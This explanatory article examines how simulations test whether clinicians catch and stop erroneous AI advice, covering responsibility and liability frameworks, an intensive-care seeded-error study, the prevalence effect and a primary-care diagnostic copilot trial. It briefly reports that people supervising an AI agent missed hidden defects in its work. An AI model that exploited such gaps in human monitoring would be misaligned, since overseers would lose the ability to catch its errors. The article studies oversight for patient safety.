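# Using simulation to test accountability and intervention when AI is used in healthcare

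## What simulation can show about responsibility and intervention

Clinical decision-support software uses data about a patient to give clinicians a finding on an X-ray, a risk score, or a recommended drug or dose. Much of this software now uses machine learning, and it makes mistakes. Usually a doctor reviews each output before it affects the patient, and hospitals rely on that review to catch errors. Simulation can test whether it does, without putting patients at risk. Researchers show prepared wrong outputs, known as seeded errors, to clinicians who are treating an actor, a mannequin or a case on paper, then record who notices and who steps in. Other simulations start after a simulated harm and record whom people blame for it.

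### One wrong dose, four questions

Suppose a hospital doctor asks such software for a starting dose of insulin. The right dose is 4 units and the software recommends 40. The doctor accepts, a nurse gives the injection, and the patient's blood sugar falls so low that she has a seizure. This is a made-up case, though not a far-fetched one. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, reported research by the clinical AI company Doximity, which describes general-purpose models as rife with dosing errors. (The same research showed Doximity's own dose-checking tool doing better, so some caution is in order.)

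The question of who is responsible for the seizure can mean at least four things, and the answers can differ. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them using a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Porter and colleagues count something as a cause of harm if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for that harm. This test identifies causes without ranking them. The software's recommendation is a cause, and so is the doctor's acceptance of it, since the other conditions would not have led to the harm without that acceptance. A developer's poor choice of training data is also a cause if it led to the error.

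Role responsibility concerns whose task it was to prevent the harm. The doctor had to check the dose, perhaps a pharmacist did too, and the developer had to test the software on doses of this kind. Porter and colleagues say that a fairly assigned task is clear, suits the context, is one the person can do with the support available, and does not conflict with their other duties. Checking every recommendation carefully may not meet the last two conditions if the doctor also has a full waiting room of patients to see.

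Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a decision or its outcome, and is part of what Porter and colleagues call moral responsibility. They distinguish being the author of an outcome from deserving blame for it. To be the author, a person must have acted voluntarily and been reasonably able to foresee the result. To deserve blame, they must also have fallen short of a duty or of the care people owe one another. A doctor may therefore owe a patient's family an explanation for an error but deserve little blame, for instance if the screen did not show the one figure that would have exposed it.

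Finally, legal liability is an obligation, enforceable in court, to compensate for harm. In common-law countries, people usually seek this compensation through a negligence claim. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty.

Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for liability but never sufficient. Vicarious responsibility is an exception to the necessity, because it can arise without any causal contribution, as Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) point out in *What's my role?*. A hospital that pays for its doctor's negligence may be an example. The software can be a cause and can have a task, but on this account it cannot owe a duty or deserve blame, so accountability and liability always rest with people and institutions.

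Lay people also distinguish between the four questions, at least in part. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), which studied bail decisions made with AI advice, participants assigned more of the task and the authority to humans than to AI systems, but assigned causal responsibility, blame and liability to both in similar measure. A questionnaire with a single item on "responsibility" would not have shown this difference.

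### The liability sink

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, use the term "liability sink" for a person who absorbs the liability for harm that others, such as a system's developers, helped to cause. The term compares that person to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a component. Their argument starts from the standard design of AI tools, in which the clinician can either accept a recommendation or replace it with their own decision. In their example, the software recommends starting insulin. The clinician may not know that the software is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and the recommendation makes the clinician more likely to doubt their own evaluation.

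If the patient is harmed, the clinician is the easiest party to sue. A negligence claim against a doctor needs less evidence than a claim against a developer, and product liability law in England is difficult to apply to developers. The doctor's employer is also vicariously liable and able to pay. The doctor could in theory recover some of the money from the developer, but the developer may have excluded that by contract.

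*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that who is liable matters even when the hospital pays, because a lawsuit still damages a clinician professionally and personally, and a developer that never faces liability has no incentive to improve its system beyond what profit requires. A harder objection to this argument is that whoever makes the final decision should be responsible for it. That seems right where the doctor had a real chance to judge the advice, but much less so where the doctor did not. Lawton and colleagues make a legal argument and do not count judgments against clinicians. Lawton declares a competing interest as "a potential liability sink" and heads clinical AI at an English hospital trust.

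### Observe, decide, intervene

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) models human oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes if necessary, and continues monitoring. The short form is observe, decide and intervene.

For example, a radiologist might use software that reads head CT scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. The software passes a scan as clear, but she looks at the images herself and sees a small bleed. She judges that the miss endangers the patient, decides to override the software, and changes the report. Gaube and colleagues add a slower loop around these steps, in which a clinical safety officer notices a pattern in the errors, a committee restricts the software to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead reports the fault to the vendor.

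Any of the steps can fail while the others work. The radiologist may look only where the software pointed and miss the bleed. She may see it but persuade herself that she is wrong. Or she may be sure of it but find that the system has already sent the report on. If a test records only the final report, researchers cannot tell which of these failures occurred, and each needs a different remedy (a better display, a clearer rule for overriding the software, or the power to hold a report).

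*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) repeats a stricter list from earlier work, on which an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Roughly, this means they can change the outcome, can know what they need to know, can control themselves, and intend to do the job. Putting someone in the role guarantees none of these. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also identifies an awkward arrangement typical of some AI-based medical diagnostics, in which developers build the system to outperform human experts and the same experts then have to supervise it.

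### Why stopping everything is no solution

An intervention here is any act that stops an AI output from taking effect unchanged. The reviewer may reject, edit or withhold the output, or escalate the case to someone more senior or better informed. Software can also escalate cases. There are four possible results, because an output is either safe or unsafe and the reviewer either stops it or lets it through.

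| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe output** | Caught error | Missed error: the patient is exposed to harm |
| **Safe output** | False stop: the patient may lose or wait for good advice | Correct acceptance |

The stop rate is the share of unsafe outputs that the reviewer prevents from taking effect. It is a weak measure on its own, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect stop rate. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) therefore treat oversight as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory separates how well an observer can tell two things apart (sensitivity) from how readily the observer raises the alarm (response bias).

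In a hypothetical test, two doctors review the same 100 recommendations, 10 of them unsafe. The first doctor stops 9 of the unsafe recommendations and 27 of the 90 safe ones, giving a stop rate of 90% and a false-stop rate of 30%. The second stops 7 unsafe recommendations and 9 safe ones, giving rates of 70% and 10%. In the usual version of signal detection theory, sensitivity is d′ = z(stop rate) − z(false-stop rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Both doctors have a d′ of about 1.8, so they are equally good at telling safe from unsafe advice, but the first is more inclined to stop a recommendation. A hospital's preference between them should depend on how much worse a missed error is than a false stop, which will vary from drug to drug.

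An experiment with medical students gives some idea of what is lost when AI advice is refused. In *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, Lyell, Lustig and colleagues gave 34 students nine short cases, each with a chest X-ray. The students had no help in three cases, saw correct findings that appeared to come from an AI in another three, and saw plausible but wrong ones in the rest. They diagnosed 60% of cases correctly without help, 81% with correct advice and 49% with wrong advice. The drop from 60% to 49% is over-reliance, which means accepting wrong AI advice that one would have rejected on one's own judgement. It appeared even though the researchers had told the students to double-check everything.

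But a student who ignored the software would be back at 60%. On these averages, the advice improves accuracy overall if it is right in more than about a third of cases, because wrong advice lowers accuracy by 11 points and right advice raises it by 21. This is only a rough guide, since it comes from a small student project and counts every misdiagnosis as equally bad. People would also presumably stop trusting a tool that was wrong most of the time.

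False stops can also slow decisions and expose doctors to legal risk. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) notes that the time taken for review can hinder decisions in medical emergencies. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research that suggests these doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) quotes a paper by Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends clinicians, which says that a doctor who rejects good advice risks an allegation of negligence, while one who follows bad advice risks becoming the liability sink. In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) resolved to seek laws protecting doctors who decline AI advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

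### Kinds of simulation

The table runs roughly from the least to the most realistic.

| Kind | What happens | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Written vignette | Clinicians read a short case with an AI output and state what they would do | Stated decisions, with one detail varied at a time |
| Wizard of Oz consultation | A clinician sees an actor patient, while a mock-up that looks like working AI shows outputs the researchers wrote in advance | What the clinician asks, says and decides, including when the software disagrees |
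| Mannequin ward | Clinicians treat a dummy patient in a mock hospital room | Actions and their timing, and who speaks up or escalates |
| Computer model of a workflow | Simulated patients pass through a simulated clinic under rules the researchers set | Delays, workload and expected errors under each rule |
| Mock jury | Lay people judge an invented malpractice case | Verdicts and blame, and which facts shift them |
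| Discussion exercise | Staff, developers or regulators talk through a scripted incident | Gaps and overlaps in what people take their tasks to be |
| Shadow running | The AI runs on live cases while the hospital hides its outputs from those giving care | How often the AI errs on real patients |

Two of these do not fit the ranking well. A computer model includes no people, so its results can be no more accurate than the error rates and reaction times that the researchers enter. A mock jury simulates a courtroom, so it provides no evidence about what happened at the bedside.

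A more realistic test does not always provide more information. Shadow running uses real patients and data, but it cannot show whether anyone would have stopped bad outputs, because nobody giving care sees them. Vignettes are highly artificial, but they let researchers change a single sentence and attribute any difference in answers to that change. In *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) used a simulation between these two extremes, with practising clinicians, actor patients and Wizard of Oz software. Discussion exercises produce few numbers, but talking or writing through a process can reveal faults that nobody had noticed. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their oversight template for an AI hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two designated overseers.

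Lyell and colleagues describe a chain that runs from using the software, through the information received, the decision and the treatment, to the patient's outcome. Tests that simulate the care itself can measure decisions and treatments, actual or intended, but not outcomes, because there is no patient. Researchers instead compare what clinicians did with a gold standard set by experts. If that standard is wrong, the stop rate will be wrong too.

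### What measurement cannot settle

Simulation can measure how people behave and whom they blame. It cannot settle what the law is, or who ought to be responsible.

If 70% of mock jurors held the insulin doctor liable, that finding about jurors would be useful to anyone deciding whether to settle a claim, but it would not change the rule a judge has to apply. Clinicians who review a simulated consultation can say whether they would have done the same. Their answers matter under the English Bolam test, which depends on whether a responsible body of fellow professionals would support the conduct, but the court still decides. In many places, there is no clear rule to predict. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* cites a November 2025 World Health Organization survey of Europe, in which fewer than one country in ten had liability standards for AI errors.

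Real lawsuits have not yet filled the gap. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* describes two claims over strokes after sinus surgery with TruDi, a navigation system to which the company Acclarent had added AI features. Acclarent's owner says no evidence links the AI to the injuries. A Texas appeals court ruled against Acclarent in September 2026, but the ruling concerned access to documents, and even the question of whether the AI caused the injuries is still open.

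No amount of data can settle who ought to be responsible without a moral premise. Suppose that 18 of 20 competent doctors accept the 40 units in a realistic test. To conclude from this that the doctor in our case deserves no blame, we must also assume that it is unfair to blame people for failing at a task that hardly anyone in their position could perform. Most people would probably accept that assumption, but a critic could answer that doctors should refuse to work with a tool they cannot check.

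Professional bodies have begun to state such premises. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports a framework that splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* (Kallur) summarises another AMA framework, which would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. No experiment could show that these are the right criteria, but a hospital can test whether a particular doctor is able to prevent the harm, given the screen and the time she has, before the software reaches a patient. The hospital can then include the result in its safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Ryan and colleagues expect courts to examine the safety case if something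 later goes wrong.

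## Imperial College's intensive-care simulation: do doctors stop unsafe doses?

Sepsis is an infection that has begun to make organs fail. In intensive care, doctors support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug such as noradrenaline that tightens the blood vessels. Too little treatment can leave the organs short of blood, and too much can cause bleeding, a stroke or a harmful build-up of fluid. Nobody knows the best doses for a given patient, so researchers have tried to learn them from hospital records with AI.

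Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock ward with a simulated version of this kind of software. The researchers wrote all its recommendations themselves and made a third of them dangerous. In Imperial College London's trial registration, *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*, the team had stated that it aimed to measure how well doctors detect such planted errors.

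### One patient, from the door to the last question

A trial began when the doctor walked into the room. A mannequin lay on the bed, next to a monitor showing its vital signs, a paper chart of observations and blood results, and a handover note with the patient's history. A researcher played the bedside nurse and could give only standard replies. The doctor examined the patient however they liked, then prescribed fluid (in millilitres an hour) and noradrenaline (in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute) for the coming hour. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 10 and said whether they wanted a senior doctor's opinion, or a second opinion if they were senior themselves.

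The AI's doses then appeared on a large screen by the bed. The doctor rated their agreement on a five-point scale, prescribed again, rated their confidence again and had another chance to ask for help. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

Asking doctors whether they agree with a recommendation is a poor substitute for asking whether they would stop it. A doctor who would give 100 ml of fluid an hour may disagree with a recommendation of 200 without thinking it will harm the patient within the hour. An overseer's job is to prevent harm, and only the question about stopping shows whether the doctor expected any. The researchers explained the difference to the doctors beforehand.

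Asking doctors whether to halt each recommendation makes their task easier, because nobody asks them this on a ward. The experiment therefore tests whether doctors recognise a dangerous dose and decide against it, but not whether they would intervene unprompted.

Each doctor saw six patients, whose sepsis came from common causes such as pneumonia or a urinary infection. The AI's recommendations were safe for four patients and unsafe for two, which gave 228 trials in all, 76 of them unsafe. The first recommendation was always safe, so that the doctor would have some trust in the software, and the order of the others varied. The researchers set no time limit and told the doctors that the AI had performed well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively.

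In one of the two unsafe trials, the nurse then pressed the doctor to change their decision. The nurse had three scripted attempts, which touched on the technology's benefits and limits and on the law.

The definition of an unsafe dose drew on earlier work. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, had listed four hazards:

- no vasopressor and almost no fluid for a patient with low blood pressure;
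- the maximum vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure;
- no fluid for a patient whose blood pressure and central venous pressure are both low, which suggests too little fluid in the circulation;
- the maximum fluid dose for a patient who has already accumulated too much.

One unsafe recommendation in the simulation was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already raised. Before the experiment, the team showed the cases to other intensive-care doctors, who agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

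### Stopped, escalated or let through

| | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recommendations stopped | 83% | 75–91% |
| Safe recommendations stopped | 29% | 21–37% |
| Unsafe recommendations stopped or escalated | 92% | 86–98% |
| Unsafe stopped, junior doctors | 79% | 65–93% |
| Unsafe stopped, senior doctors | 83% | 71–95% |
| Unsafe stopped or escalated, junior doctors | 94% | 86–100% |
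| Unsafe stopped or escalated, senior doctors | 91% | 81–100% |

The doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations (83%) and about 44 of the 152 safe ones (29%), which gives a d′ of about 1.5. The intervals are calculated as if every trial were independent, but each doctor contributed two unsafe trials, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

Some of the false stops counted in the 29% may be reasonable disagreement on a question with no settled medical answer. A "safe" recommendation was one that avoided the extremes, so a particular doctor might still have chosen a different dose. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that, among 19 of the same doctors, first fluid prescriptions differed from the group's mean for the same patient by an average of 217 ml an hour.

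Festor and colleagues' abstract reports that "92% of clinicians rejected unsafe AI recommendations vs 29% of safe ones". This is misleading because the 92% is a share of recommendations, not clinicians, and the two figures count different things. The 92% includes about seven cases in which the doctor would have let the dose run but asked for a senior opinion, while the 29% includes no such requests. Doctors asked for another opinion after 36% of safe recommendations, so the share of safe recommendations they stopped or escalated must be between 36% and 65%. That range is the fair comparison for the 92%, and it makes the doctors look much less able to tell unsafe advice from safe advice.

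Counting the seven escalated cases as caught is more defensible. The researchers assumed that a senior would most likely have rejected the dose, though they did not test this. If the seniors on call did only as well as those in the experiment, they would have caught about six of the seven, and the total would still be about 91%. Roughly six dangerous doses out of 76 would have gone through without the doctor consulting anyone else.

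Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of trials before they saw any AI dose, and in 57% after an unsafe recommendation. The main difference between junior doctors (under five years in intensive care) and senior ones was how often they asked for one. Juniors did so 70% of the time and seniors 28%, a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain. The four-point gap in their stop rates is far smaller than its margin of error, and the two subgroup figures do not quite average out to the overall 83%, so little can be concluded from it. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools might be suitable for juniors only if they have access to senior advice. A hospital that accepts this would have to provide that access at night too, and budget for the seniors' time.

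The nurse changed the minds of two of the 38 doctors (5%). Both were junior, and both went from stopping an unsafe dose to accepting it. No doctor went from accepting the dose to stopping it, though only a handful had accepted it and could have done so. With only two changes, the rate is very uncertain, and an exact calculation gives a range of roughly 1% to 18%. The result shows that a colleague can talk a doctor out of a correct intervention, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen on a ward, where the nurse may be someone the doctor has trusted for years.

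One further result complicates the picture. Doctors changed their own prescriptions in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's. The researchers measured how far each doctor moved towards the advice:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (AI's dose − first dose)

A doctor who first prescribes 0.1 micrograms of noradrenaline, sees a recommendation of 0.7 and settles on 0.16 has moved a tenth of the way towards the AI's dose. This fraction did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. But unsafe doses are usually further from the doctor's first choice, so the same fraction means a bigger change. Vasopressor prescriptions shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid prescriptions showed the opposite pattern, shifting by 40 ml an hour after unsafe advice and 80 after safe advice. A doctor may therefore refuse the AI's dose and still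 prescribe one that the AI has influenced, and a stop rate doesn't measure that influence. It is somewhat reassuring that the most heavily influenced doctors tended to ask for a second opinion.

### Where the doctors looked

All the doctors wore glasses with one camera facing the room and two facing their eyes. The equipment worked for only 19 of them, and senior doctors made up a smaller share of those 19 than of the full group. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, and used them as a stand-in for attention.

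Doctors looked at the AI screen more often when its advice was unsafe. Nagendran and colleagues counted an average of 962 fixations on the screen with unsafe advice (95% interval 861 to 1,063) and 704 with safe advice (593 to 814). Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The doctors did not look more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, so they showed no sign of returning to the patient's data to work out what had gone wrong.

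This may be less worrying than it sounds, because the doctors had just spent several minutes with that data. A doctor who has noted a high blood pressure doesn't need to read it again to reject a huge dose of vasopressor. Not rereading the data would matter more with a subtle error, where the only clue might be a blood result that the doctor had skimmed.

The screen showed four kinds of explanation around the recommendation. They imitated those available for reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns which actions lead to the best results, in this case from past patients' records. One was a sentence on how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives. Another showed how the AI predicted short-term mortality would change if the dose did. A third ranked the five pieces of patient data that had contributed most to the recommendation, and the fourth showed the three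 past examples that had most influenced the AI's training.

The eye-tracking data gave no clear sign that explanations of this sort help doctors spot flaws in the reasoning behind a dangerous dose and reject it, as developers hope. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the intervals overlap and the sample was too small to detect a difference of that size. The doctors rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings bore no relation to how much they had looked at them. A hospital that relies on a satisfaction survey could therefore easily misjudge how well explanations work.

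The design put the explanations at a disadvantage, however, because the researchers showed the same four explanations for a given patient whether the dose was safe or unsafe. A doctor therefore could not tell from the explanations alone which dose was on the screen. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge this and outline a better experiment with six groups, in which safe or unsafe advice comes with good, poor or no explanations. They also describe an earlier study of people outside medicine, in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, whether or not the explanation was good. Explanations might therefore make over-reliance worse, but the Imperial experiment cannot show whether they do.

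### Glaring errors and watched doctors

The 83% figure applies only to these doctors and doses in this simulation, and several features of the experiment probably made it higher than a hospital should expect.

The errors were extreme by design, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge could overestimate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests how much this could matter. In that experiment, a supposed AI gave 27 radiologists the wrong category for 12 of 40 mammograms. The error rate was close to the one-third at Imperial, but the errors were much less glaring. Even the very experienced radiologists rated only 46% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right. The comparison is limited because classifying an image differs from prescribing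 a drug in many ways.

For the same reason, the results do not easily apply to chatbots. *How vulnerable are doctors to unsafe hallucinatory AI suggestions?*, an earlier abstract on the experiment, describes the unsafe doses as potential hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that large language models sometimes produce. Hallucinations can be extreme, but many are plausible, and the experiment did not include any plausible unsafe doses.

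The doctors also knew people were watching them. They wore cameras on their faces, the nurse worked for the research team, and another researcher sat out of sight and noted every answer. Most people would presumably check more carefully in those conditions. The doctors also had no other patients waiting, and those with eye-tracking data took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient.

The doctors had to commit to a dose before they saw the AI's, but this may not have protected them from being led by it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this approach with 48 doctors and final-year medical students who classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half gave their own answer first and half saw the AI's first. Answering first brought no overall benefit. In the last ten cases, where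 the AI was always wrong, people who had answered first ended up with 52% correct, compared with 65% for the others.

Some of the artificial features could have the opposite effect. Intensive-care doctors normally set a target, such as a blood pressure, and leave the nurse to adjust the dose. The simulation asked them for an exact hourly dose, departing from their usual routine. They also could not watch the patient's response over time or discuss the case with a team, as they would on a real ward.

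### Why people miss errors that are rare

A third of the software's advice in the Imperial simulation was unsafe, and this error rate is probably the feature that matters most. The 2022 study by Festor and colleagues suggests a more realistic rate, because it checked the team's own dosing software, the AI Clinician, against records from real intensive-care patients. The software chose one of the four hazardous actions at 20,079 of 984,269 decision points, or about 2%, slightly less often than the doctors in those records (2.2%). Other software will have other error rates, but a hospital would be very unlikely to install a system that gave unsafe advice a third of the time.

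People catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. This is partly rational. Suppose 80% of unsafe doses look odd to a doctor, and so do 20% of safe ones. If a third of all recommendations are unsafe, an odd-looking dose is unsafe two times out of three. If only 2% are unsafe, it is unsafe about one time in thirteen. A sensible doctor in the second situation will want stronger grounds before overruling the software, and so will let more of the unsafe doses through. People also stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything.

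In signal detection terms, the first mechanism changes response bias but not sensitivity. If the Imperial doctors kept their sensitivity (d′) of 1.5 but lowered their false-stop rate from 29% to 5%, because nearly all the advice they saw was good, their stop rate would fall from 83% to about 45%. Nobody has measured whether this would happen with sepsis doses, but the possibility means a hospital cannot assume that the 83% and 29% rates apply to its own caseload.

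The best evidence from real clinical work concerns breast screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, keeping cancer rare at about 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 images in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with the 30% that the 14 radiologists had missed in the clinic. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

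Besides seeing cancer more often, the radiologists in the laboratory knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which makes rarity the likelier cause of the gap. The Imperial doctors faced frequent errors and also knew that they were in a study, so how much each factor contributed to the gap hardly matters for judging the Imperial result.

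Laboratory work isolates the effect of rarity better. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those images, even though the researchers had told them the proportion. Taking a majority vote among several students made this worse, because a majority repeats any error that most individuals make. Escalation on a ward differs from a vote because one alert senior can stop a dose alone, but a senior who also rarely sees a bad recommendation may well share the junior's bias.

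Other experiments had people check software, which is closer to the doctor's situation. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, asked online participants to find a letter T among similar shapes with the help of a mock AI that was right between 50% and 95% of the time. People were less likely to notice the AI's errors when its accuracy was very high. Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, gave 73 people a 40-minute monitoring task in which the automation failed only twice. When it missed a target, 34% noticed, and when it raised a false alarm, 67% did. Those who did not notice a failure came to trust the system more, which may make them less likely to notice the next one.

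In both these experiments, people found it harder to spot something the software had left out than something it had wrongly flagged. The Imperial software always showed doctors a number they could react to. When software fails to warn that a patient is deteriorating, its user has nothing to reject, so we can't infer from the 83% figure how doctors would cope.

The evidence is mixed. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor three automated displays that were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. Participants detected failures about as often on each display. But each person watched all three at once, and Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people form a single level of trust in the whole system. If so, the study provides little evidence about someone who works for months with one tool that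 is nearly always right.

People also don't automatically catch errors once they become common. In the experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, the AI's accuracy fell in steps from 90% to zero over 40 heart sounds, but only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards that it had become less reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites similar work in which people detected more failures when automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people working without it.

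Frequent errors probably also make doctors stop more safe doses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports an attempt to counter the prevalence effect by adding fake targets to a search task modelled on breast screening. Participants found more of the targets, but in one experiment their false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. The 29% of safe doses stopped at Imperial may therefore also be higher than it would be on a ward, where doctors would have less reason to be suspicious.

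Occasional reminders that the software can fail might help, but perhaps only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They resolved 12 of 24 of these right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small. The Imperial doctors met two dangerous doses within six patients, so the first may have put them on guard for the second, whereas a doctor on a real ward might go weeks between dangerous doses.

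Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely slip known cases into normal work to audit it, as their study did. Their radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report, and none said that they had recognised one beforehand. This method keeps errors rare and the reader unsuspecting, which the mock ward could not do. It would be much harder to use in intensive care, because a doctor at the bedside would notice a patient who did not exist, whereas a screening radiologist reads images of people they have never met. The hospital would have to attach the false recommendation to a real patient and be certain of intercepting it if the doctor agreed.

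## Simulated primary care: which AI errors get past the doctor?

In the study by Festor and colleagues, intensive-care doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses, but each dose was a number they could compare with one they had just chosen. In primary care, AI advice is often written text, such as a list of possible diagnoses or a draft reply to a patient, and wrong advice can read much like correct advice.

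### A copilot that listens to the consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and suggests diagnoses while the doctor and patient are still talking. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid's public health service each saw 20 virtual patients in April and May 2025, working from home with a headset. The affiliations listed on the paper include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

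GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, played the patients. The researchers gave it the details of each case and told it to answer only what the doctor asked and never to reveal the diagnosis. Doctors could ask for a physical examination or a simple test at the practice, but not for scans or laboratory work. The researchers chose the 40 cases for their difficulty.

When the assistant was switched on, the doctor saw a running list of possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and suggested questions and examinations. The assistant received the conversation but not the case description, so it had no details of the case beyond those that came up in the conversation. Afterwards, the doctor submitted one to three diagnoses.

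A computer decided at random, for each case, whether the doctor would see the assistant's suggestions, so each doctor worked both with and without them. If the researchers had instead split the 13 doctors into two groups, two or three unusually good doctors in the same group could have decided the result. The random assignment was uneven, with 140 consultations with the assistant and 120 without, and one doctor had it in 15 of 20 cases. The statistical model accounts for this by giving every doctor and every case its own baseline.

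Three other family doctors judged whether the diagnoses were correct. They saw the doctor's diagnoses, the AI's suggestions and the right answer, but nothing that showed whether the doctor had seen the suggestions. Knowing this might have made them more or less generous about a near miss. They decided by majority, and the three agreed very closely.

The main measure was Top-3 accuracy, the share of consultations in which at least one of the submitted diagnoses was correct. This is lenient, but it suits a doctor who has no test results yet and mainly needs to include the right disease among those to test for. Top-3 accuracy was 75% with the assistant and 65% without it. After adjustment, the figures were 74.6% and 62.3%, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 22.6). Counting only the first diagnosis, the adjusted figures were 57% and 48%, a difference that could be due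 to chance.

The benefit over ordinary practice is probably smaller, because the doctors without the assistant could not look anything up or ask a colleague. The benefit also seemed to depend on how hard the case was. With the assistant, doctors did 44 points better in the hardest quarter of cases and about 8 points worse in the easiest quarter. Some of this pattern comes from ranking cases by how well doctors did without the assistant, because a case that a few of them got wrong through bad luck counted as hard and then had plenty of room to improve.

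### Over-reliance or coincidence?

This study used the assistant's own errors, which were frequent enough that none had to be seeded. The diagnosis it rated as likely was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations where doctors could see it. In 29 of those 51, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion.

Some of the 29 may not be over-reliance, because the doctors might have made the same error without seeing the suggestion. A doctor and a computer can independently mistake a blood clot in the lung for a chest infection. The doctor's questions may also have influenced the suggestion. The assistant's only information was the conversation, so a doctor who asked mostly about infection would have given it evidence about infection.

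The researchers therefore ran the assistant in the background of the other 120 consultations but hid its suggestions, so any match there could not have been caused by the doctor reading the screen.

| | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 140 | 120 |
| AI suggestion wrong | 51 | 47 |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion | 29 (57% of 51) | 19 (40% of 47) |
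| Doctor's first diagnosis matched a correct suggestion | 73 | 47 |
| Doctor's first diagnosis correct | 79 | 61 |

At the hidden rate of 40%, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened anyway, so the display may have caused about eight.

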